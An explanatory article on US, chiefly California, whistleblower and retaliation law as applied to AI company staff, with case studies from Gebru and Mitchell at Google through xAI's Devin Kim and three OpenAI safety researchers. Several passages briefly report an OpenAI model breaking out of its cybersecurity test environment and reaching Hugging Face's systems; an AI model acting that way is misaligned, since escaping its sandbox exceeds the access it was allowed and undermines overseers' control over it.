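# Retaliation against employees who press for AI safeguards: the documented cases and the legal remedies

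## What retaliation means in law, and why AI safety warnings fit it badly

In employment law, retaliation is harm that an employer does to an employee because the employee raised a concern or refused to take part in something. Dismissal is the most obvious form, but a demotion, a pay cut or the loss of promised shares can also count. The law developed around familiar wrongs such as fraud, false testimony and unsafe workplaces. In recent years, employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have raised a different kind of concern, that their employer is building or releasing something dangerous without adequate safeguards. Some say they lost their jobs for raising it, though the companies usually give another reason.

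In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind described the legal difficulty in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

### At-will employment and its exceptions

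Employment in the United States is at will by default, which means either side may end it at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid. California writes this rule into section 2922 of its Labor Code. As Glick explains in *Wrongful termination in violation of public policy* (2015), an employer there may dismiss an at-will employee for an arbitrary or irrational reason, or for no reason. So an engineer fired because a director disliked her tone in meetings has no claim on those facts alone, even if the firing was unfair. She would have a claim only if an exception to the at-will rule applied.

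Union contracts usually allow dismissal only for cause, such as misconduct or poor performance. Individual contracts can do the same, but according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), US companies typically negotiate them only with high-level employees. A research scientist at an AI company is therefore probably an at-will employee, even if highly paid.

Legislatures have made other exceptions to the at-will rule, including bans on dismissal because of race or sex and whistleblower statutes. Courts have added three more, and Muhl (2001), in *The employment-at-will doctrine*, counted the states that recognised each as of October 2000. Forty-three of the 50 states recognised a public-policy exception, which bars dismissals that violate an established state policy. Thirty-eight recognised implied contracts, which an employer can create by, for example, promising in a handbook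 to dismiss only for just cause. Eleven recognised an implied duty of good faith in the employment relationship. California was one of six states with all three exceptions, while New York had only the implied contract. The counts are a quarter of a century old, so they show the general pattern but can't be relied on for any one state's current law.

A company's written assurance that nobody will suffer for raising concerns may give AI staff an implied contract. But an employer can usually prevent this by stating clearly in the same handbook that its policies create no contractual rights.

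The public-policy exception matters more here. It began in a California appeal court in 1959, with the case of Peter Petermann, a business agent for the Teamsters Union. The union had told him to lie to a legislative committee investigating corruption in the union. He told the truth, and the union fired him the next day. The court held that he could sue, because a state that makes perjury a crime cannot sensibly let an employer punish someone for refusing to commit it.

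Courts in other states then disagreed about how far "public policy" extends. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court allowed a suit by a man who had lost his job after telling police about a co-worker's possible crimes, although no Illinois statute required or authorised him to do so. Two years later the Wisconsin Supreme Court took the narrower view that an employee has no claim merely because their conduct was praiseworthy or brought the public some benefit. A researcher who warns of a risk that no statute addresses would be in a similar position. New York's highest court declined to create the exception at all and left the matter to the legislature.

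In California, a public-policy dismissal claim, which lawyers call a Tameny claim after a 1980 case, must rest on a fundamental policy laid down in law. The state's model jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2430. Wrongful Discharge in Violation of Public Policy* (2025), gives the example of an employee fired for refusing to fix prices.

### What the employee has to prove

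Retaliation claims differ by statute, but nearly all require a protected disclosure, an adverse action and a causal link between the two. For example, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2025) lists these elements for claims under Labor Code section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute.

A protected disclosure is a report that the law protects because of its content, its recipient and the employee's belief in it. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation, and need not be right about the law or cite the statute. The employee's motive is irrelevant. A report can be protected even if making it is part of the employee's ordinary duties, or if the employer already knows about the problem. Both points are important for safety staff, whose job is to tell the company what is wrong with its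 models.

An adverse action is a dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or other step serious enough to count as harm in law. In California, it must materially affect the terms, conditions or privileges of the job. Courts exclude slights, such as a curt reply, that would only anger or upset a reasonable person, partly because judges do not want to manage workplaces. Dismissal easily qualifies. Exclusion from launch decisions, or loss of the computing power that a research project needs, is much harder to classify.

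Employers usually contest the causal link. In California the employee has to show that the disclosure was a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the decision, even if legitimate reasons did too. The employer can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway (the same-decision defence). Other laws can require a closer link. Much of the evidence in these cases concerns whether the employer's stated reason is the real one or a pretext.

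### Four kinds of conduct that the law treats differently

Most whistleblower statutes are narrower than the everyday meaning of the word, so an employee's legal protection depends heavily on what they actually did. In ordinary speech, a whistleblower is anyone who speaks up. Scholars have used the word nearly as broadly. A definition quoted in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, covers disclosures of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" to anyone who may be able to act on them.

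California's general statute covers a concern raised inside the company if the person who receives it has authority over the employee, or authority to investigate or correct the problem. Telling a manager qualifies, but telling a friend on another team may well not, and whether a complaint in a chat channel qualifies could depend on who reads it. OpenAI answered the 2024 letter partly by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline", as Axios reported in *OpenAI insiders' call*, but the legal status of a hotline report still depends on what it contains and who receives it.

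Reporting to an authority means going to a regulator, a prosecutor or another public body. Whistleblower statutes exist largely to get information to such bodies, so disputes over these reports are usually about their content rather than who received them.

Going public, which includes posts, interviews and leaks to journalists, is the most exposed of the four. California's model instruction does not list the public among the recipients. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, now before Congress, would not cover disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. The First Amendment does not help either, because it restrains the government, not private employers. The signatories of the 2024 letter therefore asked the companies to promise voluntarily that staff could share risk-related confidential information publicly once other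 processes had failed. They accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous internal process if one existed.

California law gives employees less protection for refusing to take part in something, for example by declining to sign off on a release, than for reporting it. An employee who reports a violation needs only a reasonable belief that the law was broken, but one who refuses a task has to show that it really would have broken the law, and the judge decides that question. An employee who misreads a statute in good faith can therefore be protected for reporting a release but not for refusing to sign off on it.

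Real disputes tend to involve more than one kind of act. In a single week, a researcher might write to a manager, decline to approve a test report and then post about it, and the company might say it objected only to the post. A court has to consider each act separately to decide which ones the law protected.

### Dangerous but lawful

The harder problem is that an AI safety warning may not report anything illegal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a state working group wrote before the legislature passed its AI safety statute, draws on a survey of whistleblower laws in several jurisdictions and finds that many focus on violations of law. Its example is a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be risky but may break no law.

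Bullock and Arnold give a fuller hypothetical. A routine internal evaluation shows that a new model, with a little prompting, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company, under pressure from competitors, adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could get around, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. An employee then reports the true results to a government agency in confidence. After a disaster, a prosecutor might make some broad criminal law fit, but before one, it is very uncertain whether the company's conduct was illegal. In mid-2025 Bullock and Arnold doubted that the employee would have any recourse if the company fired her.

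Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), who argue for a federal statute in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how an OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a public body. They add that most state laws cover only reports of legal violations, with New York the exception.

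Congress has protected workers who report danger one group at a time, and it has not yet protected AI developers' staff as such. Federal law protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, and railway workers who report hazardous conditions. A 2013 federal law, which *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) discusses, gives similar protection to the staff of government contractors.

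The law has a respectable reason to tie protection to lawbreaking. People at AI companies disagree about risk every day, and if each disagreement became a protected disclosure, a company could hardly dismiss a persistent critic for any reason without facing a lawsuit. California's courts have worried that routine workplace friction would produce a large number of undeserving whistleblowers. A very broad law might also let a disgruntled employee take trade secrets to a competitor, as Bullock and Arnold concede. Judges are at least equipped to decide whether a rule was broken. But illegality is a good proxy for serious wrongdoing only where the rules have had time to catch up, and in AI they mostly have not.

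A hypothetical case shows the difference between warning of a danger and reporting a violation of law. Dana tests models at a large AI company in San Francisco. On Monday she emails her manager that the new model "could help someone make a pathogen". On Thursday she emails again to say that the company skipped a test the law requires. Two weeks later the company dismisses her. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, can require such a test because it makes the largest developers comply with the safety frameworks they publish (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

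Dana's Thursday email gives her a stronger legal claim than her Monday email, although Monday's is more alarming. The general statute covers Thursday's email because it describes what she reasonably takes to be a violation and went to someone with authority over her. That holds even if the skipped test would have found nothing. Monday's email describes a danger but no violation, so under the general statute it looks like an opinion that the company's plans are unwise, which California's model instruction expressly leaves unprotected. SB 53 may protect it, but only if Dana's job falls within a defined group of safety staff and the danger is grave enough.

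The order of events also matters. If the evidence shows that her manager decided on Tuesday to dismiss her, out of anger at the first email, then the second email cannot have contributed to the dismissal, and the protected disclosure in it does not help her. If she had written on Monday that the model could help someone make a pathogen and that nobody had run the legally required test for it, her warning would have had a much stronger claim to protection. A report of a suspected violation does not lose protection just because it also calls the decision reckless.

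### What a court can order

Compensatory damages cover the employee's losses, including lost pay, lost equity and distress. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-4602. Whistleblower Protection* (2015), a model verdict form, has separate lines for past and future losses and for mental suffering. Punitive damages are extra money meant to punish and deter especially bad conduct. Proving retaliation does not by itself entitle an employee to them.

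A declaratory judgment is a court's binding statement of the parties' rights, which by itself orders no payment. A former employee might want one declaring that a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company, has no legal force. Reinstatement is an order to give the employee the job back. If the two sides can no longer work together, a court may instead award expected future earnings.

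### Two accounts of the same dismissal

A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, is one side's account. Dunya News reported in *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) that Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, claims his efforts to put guardrails on the chatbot Grok made him a target. That claim is an allegation until a judge or jury finds it true. A company's statement is also one side's account, often written by people who expect to be sued.

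OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. The researchers say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). All three had been posting regularly about AI safety in the weeks before (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). That timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with three outspoken people having broken a rule about information.

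Both sides' accounts in such a dispute can be true. An employee may have annoyed management with warnings and also broken a policy. Under a contributing-factor test, that employee may still win unless the employer proves that the policy breach alone would have led to the same result. Only a ruling made after hearing evidence resolves that question, and a settlement usually contains no finding either way.

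## Dismissals of safety advocates, and the reasons the companies gave

Between December 2020 and October 2026, at least nine people who had pressed for safeguards at Google, OpenAI, xAI or the robot maker Figure AI lost their jobs in disputes that became public. No court appears to have decided whether any of them suffered retaliation. Two have sued. For the other seven, the public evidence is mainly social media posts, press statements, interviews and leaked emails.

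### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Margaret Mitchell founded Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the social harms of AI systems, and led it with Timnit Gebru. In 2020 they and several co-authors wrote a paper on large language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They warned about the energy these models consume, the prejudices the models absorb from web text, and how easily readers mistake fluent output for understanding. That November, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it.

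Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what they objected to. She wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal mailing list to criticise how Google treated women and minority staff. In early December 2020 Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and said parts of the mailing-list email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant work and had arrived for review a day before its deadline, when reviewers were supposed to have two weeks. Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the distress her departure had caused and promised a review, but did not concede that Google had dismissed her. Gebru does not appear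 to have sued.

Whether she resigned would have mattered a great deal in court, because someone who leaves voluntarily has usually suffered no adverse action. It also matters whether Google was reacting to her paper or her email. The email probably had firmer legal protection, because she complained in it of unequal treatment at work, and US law has long forbidden retaliation against people who oppose discrimination. The harms described in the paper were mostly lawful.

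Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. In January 2021 Google locked her out of her work account. Axios reported that she had been using automated scripts to search her own messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google dismissed her on 19 February, saying that a review had found several breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. She does not appear to have sued either. If Axios's report is accurate, the conduct that Google called a security breach was at least partly an attempt to document mistreatment of a colleague, though Google's rules may still have prohibited it.

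### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

Aschenbrenner belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. He wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI did too little to protect its algorithmic secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. He shared the memo with the board after what he described as a major security incident. By his account, relayed in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, the human resources department called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive and gave him an official warning for going to the board.

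OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The Decoder, summarising a report in The Information, said the reason was an alleged leak of confidential information. OpenAI dismissed a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, on the same ground. Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had spent some time on the safety team, but what he had pressed for, if anything, is not public. A month later, Fortune (2024) still cited reports as its source for the reason Aschenbrenner was dismissed.

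Aschenbrenner responded that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures needed on the way to human-level AI, and that he had removed anything sensitive before sending it to three outside researchers for comment. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for such AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI had told him that it fired him, rather than just warning him, because of the security memo. OpenAI told the New York Times the following month that his concerns had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security. He does not appear to have taken legal action.

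Aschenbrenner's claim about the memo matters most, because employers very rarely tell an employee that a warning is why they are losing their job. If OpenAI did, it would be close to an admission. But the only public evidence for the remark, and for his description of the interviews before his dismissal, is his own recollection. He said that in those interviews OpenAI asked about his views on safety, his team's loyalty to the company and what he had done when the board tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. The conclusion thezvi drew, that OpenAI was treating any raising of concerns as a threat, is a fair reading of his account but adds no independent evidence that the account is right.

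### Robert Gruendel at Figure AI

Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, which builds humanoid robots in California. He says he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also objected that the company had gutted a safety plan after showing it to investors who then put money in, which he thought could be fraud.

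Figure dismissed Gruendel in September 2025, days after what he describes as his most direct and best-documented complaints. He says the company told him its business direction had changed. After he sued in federal court in California in November 2025, a spokesperson told CNBC that Figure had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods, which the company would discredit in court. Gruendel calls the stated reason a pretext and seeks compensatory and punitive damages. No court appears to have ruled on whether his account is true.

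Gruendel's warnings fit existing law better than most. Legislators have dealt for a century with workplace hazards like a machine that might injure the people working next to it, and whistleblower statutes commonly cover reports that a company misled investors. The two reasons attributed to Figure, a change in the company's direction and Gruendel's own poor performance, are different but compatible, since companies often give a gentle reason at the dismissal and a harsher one once litigation starts. His lawyers will probably emphasize the difference.

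### Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI

Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice-president for product policy, in charge of the rules on how people may use its products. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that she had opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations with adults. She had told colleagues she feared it would harm some users, that OpenAI's defences against child-exploitation material were not good enough, and that the company could not reliably keep adult content away from teenagers.

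OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after she took a leave of absence. According to the Journal, the stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called that allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She has not publicly announced a lawsuit.

Outsiders have little way to judge an accusation like this. Personnel investigations are confidential, so neither the colleague's complaint nor the evidence for it is public. The complaint could be sincere and unrelated to the adult-mode dispute, or managers who wanted her gone could have acted on a weak complaint they would otherwise have dropped.

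### Devin Kim at xAI

Kim's case has the fullest public account, but almost all of it comes from his side. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, set it out in the complaint, *Devin Kim vs. X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026), which they filed in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026 as case 26CV495445. SpaceX is a defendant because it acquired xAI in February 2026 and, according to the complaint, took on its liabilities.

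Kim joined xAI as an engineer in April 2024, when the company had about thirty employees, and at first reported directly to Elon Musk. He had worked at Amazon and at Scale AI, where he led a project that produced data for training AI systems to detect harmful content. At xAI he built Starfleet Academy, the platform on which thousands of workers later collected training data. In December 2024 the company promoted him to lead its research tools, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder. The promotion helps his lawsuit because it makes a later claim of poor performance harder to believe, at least for the period before it.

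Kim says his warnings began in the same month. After xAI released an image generator for its chatbot Grok, he complained to Ba and to Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, that safety had too few people and too little support. In January 2025 he warned that Grok could give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. He repeated the warning in July and proposed remedies, including stricter tests for biological risks and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. Kim says Ba responded that "AI safety is useless". He also recalls Ba saying in the autumn of 2024 that "AI will kill us all anyway".

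A second set of complaints concerned bias. In June 2025 Kim and Hendrycks started a project to measure Grok's political slant and whether it treated racial groups differently. On 8 July, Grok began praising Hitler on the social network X and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed bad code, but Kim blames clumsy instructions. He says the company added them to counteract a supposed bias in the model, when it should have retrained the model instead. After the incident, Kim moved to the safety team full time. In August he wrote a report on discrimination in the model and sent it to xAI's legal department. Ba also received a copy. Kim presented the findings to the head of legal and later to Musk.

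On Friday 12 September 2025, Kim gave Musk a progress report. According to Kim, Musk said in that meeting that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric used to evaluate xAI's models, and that Ba could not. Kim and Hendrycks planned to present their work to the company's leaders the following week. On the evening of Monday 15 September, Ba came to Kim's desk, took him to an interview room, told him the safety project was "not working out" and said Kim and xAI should part. Kim phoned Hendrycks, who said there was no basis for the dismissal. Ba had Kim end the call, told him he was fired and left. A human resources representative took Kim's laptop and walked him out.

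That night Hendrycks called to say he had argued with Ba again and that Ba had kept changing his reason. Kim messaged Musk asking for his job back and got no reply.

The complaint quotes only one reason for the dismissal, "not working out." xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). So in this case, unlike the others, the public has the company's reason only through the employee who disputes it. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight also write in their opening summary that Ba "made and rescinded a series of false accusations" in the meeting, but the detailed account of the meeting does not say what those accusations were. In that account, the claim that Ba's reasons kept shifting rests on what Hendrycks told Kim by phone, so Hendrycks's own testimony will probably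 matter more than any document. The defence will have reason to question him about his connection to Kim, who is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks helped to found.

Kim's account is consistent with motives other than retaliation. Three days before the dismissal, Musk had told one of Ba's subordinates that Ba did not seem to understand how xAI evaluated its models. If Ba acted because he felt humiliated, or feared further humiliation at the coming presentation, a jury would have to decide whether that motive was separate from anger at Kim's reports. Kim also alleges that xAI wanted to stop his shares from vesting. California's contributing-factor test lets him argue both that motive and retaliation.

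The complaint portrays Musk rather favorably. Kim says Musk expected the company to follow the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored those instructions. In August 2025, according to Kim, Ba misdescribed a coding model to avoid tests that EU rules required, and Musk had to step in. This makes the story more plausible in one way, since the jury need not believe that the whole company opposed safety, but it also makes Musk's silence on the night of the dismissal harder to interpret.

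Kim makes five claims:

1. **Retaliation under Labor Code section 1102.5(b)**, California's general whistleblower statute. Kim lists reports to seven people, including Ba, Hendrycks, the head of legal and Musk. He says he reasonably believed xAI was breaking laws on weapons information, discrimination, unfair competition and consumer deception.
2. **Retaliation under Labor Code section 98.6(a)**, a neighbouring provision. His lawyers argue that it protects whatever section 1102.5 protects.
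3. **Dismissal in violation of public policy**, a Tameny claim. It rests on the two Labor Code sections and on Government Code section 11549.63, which declares that AI systems should not discriminate and calls for "proactive guardrails" against risks such as bioterrorism.
4. **Unfair competition**, under section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code. Kim argues that the retaliation was itself an unlawful business practice, which cost him pay and harmed competitors that obey the law.
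5. **Breach of the covenant of good faith and fair dealing**, an implied promise in every contract not to deprive the other side of its benefits. This is where he alleges that xAI fired him partly to keep his equity from vesting.

The first four claims depend heavily on each other. If a court decided that Kim had reported dangers but no suspected violations, the first two would fail and the Government Code section would be the only remaining basis for the third. The fifth is less tied to the others because it depends on his contract and on why xAI ended it when it did.

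To deal with the problem that some of his warnings were about lawful dangers, his lawyers connect those about bombs and biological weapons to a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. section 842(p), which forbids giving people weapons instructions while knowing that they plan a violent crime. That statute is an awkward fit for a chatbot that answers strangers. The August report on racial bias seems to support a stronger claim, because it was in writing, went to the legal department, and described treatment that an ordinary employee might well think illegal. SB 53, the state's AI safety statute, came too late to help, as the governor signed it two weeks after the dismissal.

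Kim asks for a declaratory judgment that xAI's practices were unlawful, nominal damages (a token sum that recognises a breach of rights), compensatory damages for financial loss and distress, punitive damages, legal fees and costs, and interest. He names no total and demands a jury trial. He does not expressly ask for his job back, although he had asked Musk for it on the night he lost it. Six months is early in a California civil case, and no judge or jury appears to have ruled on the allegations.

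### Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni at OpenAI

These three dismissals followed the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, to investigate independently. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal records, and METR published a detailed report in late August. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak was the technical point of contact for that investigation. Balesni worked on OpenAI's own inquiry into the hack and on commitments across AI companies to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow what a model is doing and why.

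Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. According to the three, she coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. Huo reported that in July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for such a slowdown.

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. Korbak, one of those dismissed, later said that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

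OpenAI expanded its public explanation over the next eight days, but it has not published what any of the three researchers did. On 1 October the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The same day it said there had been a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and told Huo that each of the three had broken the rules more than once.

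What the researchers say OpenAI told them privately is more concrete, and it differs from person to person:

- Korbak says the company told him, orally and never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. It gave no details of what he had said or when. His answer was "Talking to METR was my job."
- Balesni says that in his exit call OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies ever sharing any. The three wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
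- Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting work, and that when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, which never happened.

In her reported answer, Wang explained why she still had access to the inbox. She did not directly address whether she opened it after her reason for using it had ended, which is presumably what a company would object to. Korbak's answer has a similar gap, because someone whose job is to talk to an auditor can still tell the auditor something he has no permission to share. In both cases, OpenAI could supply the missing fact from its own records but has not.

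OpenAI's statements are also in tension. The company did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. But Huo paraphrased it as saying that the mishandling "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint. METR could say whether it received anything it should not have, but it declined to comment.

The three people were dismissed at once, on what seem to be unrelated grounds. This may have resulted from a leak investigation, since an investigation that starts with one suspected leak often examines several people's accounts and finds different breaches by each. Or managers may have decided whom to remove and then searched for breaches. Newspaper reports would look the same in either case. A leak had occurred by 1 September, when The Information published an article about security concerns over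 OpenAI's Astra model and the difficulty of monitoring it. The three deny being its source. Their denial suggests that people inside the company suspected them, and Wang complained that staff were hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit them.

The denial comes from a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, which the three made public on 8 October. They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor its models, keep its promise to host outside auditors permanently, and let its safety researchers keep talking openly with people outside the company. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending or narrowing METR's access. They also wrote that dismissals "executed and communicated so abruptly" were chilling the company's open culture.

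OpenAI replied that it agreed with the recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. An unnamed research leader had already told staff much the same in an internal memo on 7 October, adding "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The agreement is somewhat reassuring about the policies, but it is weak evidence about the dismissals, because a company can accept advice and still resent the people who gave it, especially if they gave it in public. Showing that the researchers' outspokenness did not prompt the investigation would take much more evidence, such as the date it started.

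None of the three had announced a lawsuit by early December 2026. Balesni invited OpenAI to send them any specific concerns in writing, but predicted that it would not because he believes the stated reason is a pretext. In *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives had written to Altman. They asked him to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on new models in place until independent oversight existed. The letter puts political pressure on OpenAI but does not affect whether the dismissals were lawful.

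### How the stated reasons compare

The companies cited mishandling of information in five of the nine departures: Mitchell's, Aschenbrenner's and those of the three OpenAI researchers in 2026. This is probably partly because safety researchers test unreleased models, keep records of what went wrong, send drafts to outside experts and answer auditors' questions. A broadly written confidentiality policy can make almost any of these a breach. Even an employer acting in good faith will therefore catch safety staff breaking the rules more often than staff who work on billing, for example, and an employer acting in bad faith can usually find a breach to cite.

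Whether an employee broke company policy does not settle whether the dismissal was retaliation. If two engineers forward the same planning document to the same outside researcher, and the company dismisses only the one who has been criticising its safety tests, the accusation against her is true but still looks like a pretext. A manager might also fire an engineer in the sincere belief that he leaked a document, and later learn that somebody else did it. That dismissal is unfair, but it was not punishment for a warning. To tell such cases apart, a court needs to know what the policy said, how the company treated others who broke it, and whether the investigation began before or after the warning. None of the employers in the five cases has published that information. They may have good reasons, since the details could expose trade secrets or other employees' private data, but their silence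 is not evidence that the dismissals were justified.

As far as is known, the employers of Gruendel and Kim, the two people who sued, did not accuse them of mishandling information. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, but an employee accused of leaking has an extra reason not to sue, because the company may countersue. Confidentiality terms and exit agreements, such as the ones OpenAI asked departing staff to sign until 2024, can further discourage a suit.

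The table compares the cases. In the last column, "none known" means the person has not publicly announced a legal claim.

| Person | Employer and date of departure | What they pressed for | Company's reason | Person's answer | Legal step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Google, December 2020 | Publication of a paper on the harms of language models; fairer treatment of staff | She resigned; the paper fell short of its standards; her email was unfit for a manager | She never resigned | None known |
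| Margaret Mitchell | Google, February 2021 | The same research; fair treatment of Gebru | Removal of confidential documents and private data | She had raised concerns about inequity and Gebru's firing | None known |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, April 2024 | Stronger security against espionage | Leaking, according to press reports | He had removed sensitive details; his memo to the board was the real cause | None known |
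| Robert Gruendel | Figure AI, September 2025 | Protection of people from robot injuries; an honest safety plan for investors | Change of business direction, by his account; later, poor performance | Pretext | Federal lawsuit, November 2025; no known ruling on the merits |
| Devin Kim | xAI, September 2025 | Tests and safeguards against weapons advice and racial bias | Safety project "not working out", by his account | Retaliation, and a wish to stop his equity vesting | California lawsuit, June 2026; no known ruling on the merits |
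| Ryan Beiermeister | OpenAI, January 2026 | Protection of users, especially minors, from an "adult mode" | Sex discrimination against a colleague, according to press reports | "Absolutely false" | None known |
| Tomek Korbak | OpenAI, around 1 October 2026 | Outside audits; models that people can monitor | Mishandling sensitive information | Talking to METR was his job | None known |
| Mikita Balesni | OpenAI, around 1 October 2026 | Outside audits; models that people can monitor | Mishandling sensitive information | He never shared intellectual property | None known |
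| Jasmine Wang | OpenAI, around 1 October 2026 | Slower development; outside audits | Mishandling sensitive information | OpenAI gave her the email access and failed to remove it | None known |

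## How safety staff lose influence without being dismissed

Many more safety researchers have resigned from OpenAI than the company is known to have dismissed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that of roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term risks of very capable AI, only about 16 remained by August 2024. He thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI pushed safety-minded staff to the margins. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about risk was crucial.

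Sidelining means taking away an employee's or team's influence, resources or access without dismissing anyone. It can be a punishment, but companies also move people and budgets for ordinary reasons, and the people they move usually keep their salaries. A sidelined employee who sues must therefore show that the company did something serious enough to count as an adverse action, a problem that a dismissed colleague doesn't have.

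### How serious the harm must be

California's test comes from the California Supreme Court's decision in *Yanowitz v. L'Oreal USA, Inc.* (2005). Elysa Yanowitz, a regional sales manager, refused an executive's order to fire a saleswoman he found not attractive enough. L'Oreal did not dismiss Yanowitz. By her account, over the following months her superiors asked her subordinates for complaints about her, berated her in front of them, refused resources she wanted for one of them, and would not wait for her written reply to a memo criticizing her. She went on stress leave and did not return.

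Yanowitz wanted the court to count as retaliation any treatment likely to deter employees from speaking up. The court chose a stricter test, which requires a material effect on the terms, conditions or privileges of the job. But it interpreted that test broadly to include treatment likely to impair a reasonable employee's performance or chances of promotion. It also held that judges should consider a series of acts together, since retaliation need not be "one swift blow". The court concluded that a jury could find that L'Oreal had retaliated, but did not decide whether it had.

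The case arose under California's anti-discrimination statute. Later in 2005, a state appeal court applied the same test to section 1102.5, the general whistleblower law, in *Patten v. Grant Joint Union High School District*. The court let a school principal pursue a claim over a transfer to a smaller school at the same pay, because an ambitious administrator could reasonably see the move as a setback.

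Federal discrimination law now requires employees to prove less harm. An employee who suffers retaliation for complaining of discrimination need only show treatment that might have "dissuaded a reasonable worker" from complaining, according to the Ninth Circuit's *10.11 Civil Rights—Title VII—“Adverse Employment Action” Defined*, a note for federal judges on instructing juries. Sperino (2025) explains that the US Supreme Court has held that direct victims of discrimination do not have to prove material harm. Neither rule helps an employee whose complaint was about a dangerous model rather than discrimination.

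Suppose Dana, the tester who reported that a legally required test had been skipped, had kept her job, but over four months her manager stopped inviting her to launch reviews, halved her computing budget, turned down her conference paper and gave her best project to a colleague. Each decision could pass for ordinary management, but a jury applying the *Yanowitz* test could consider all four together and might well conclude that they had stalled her career.

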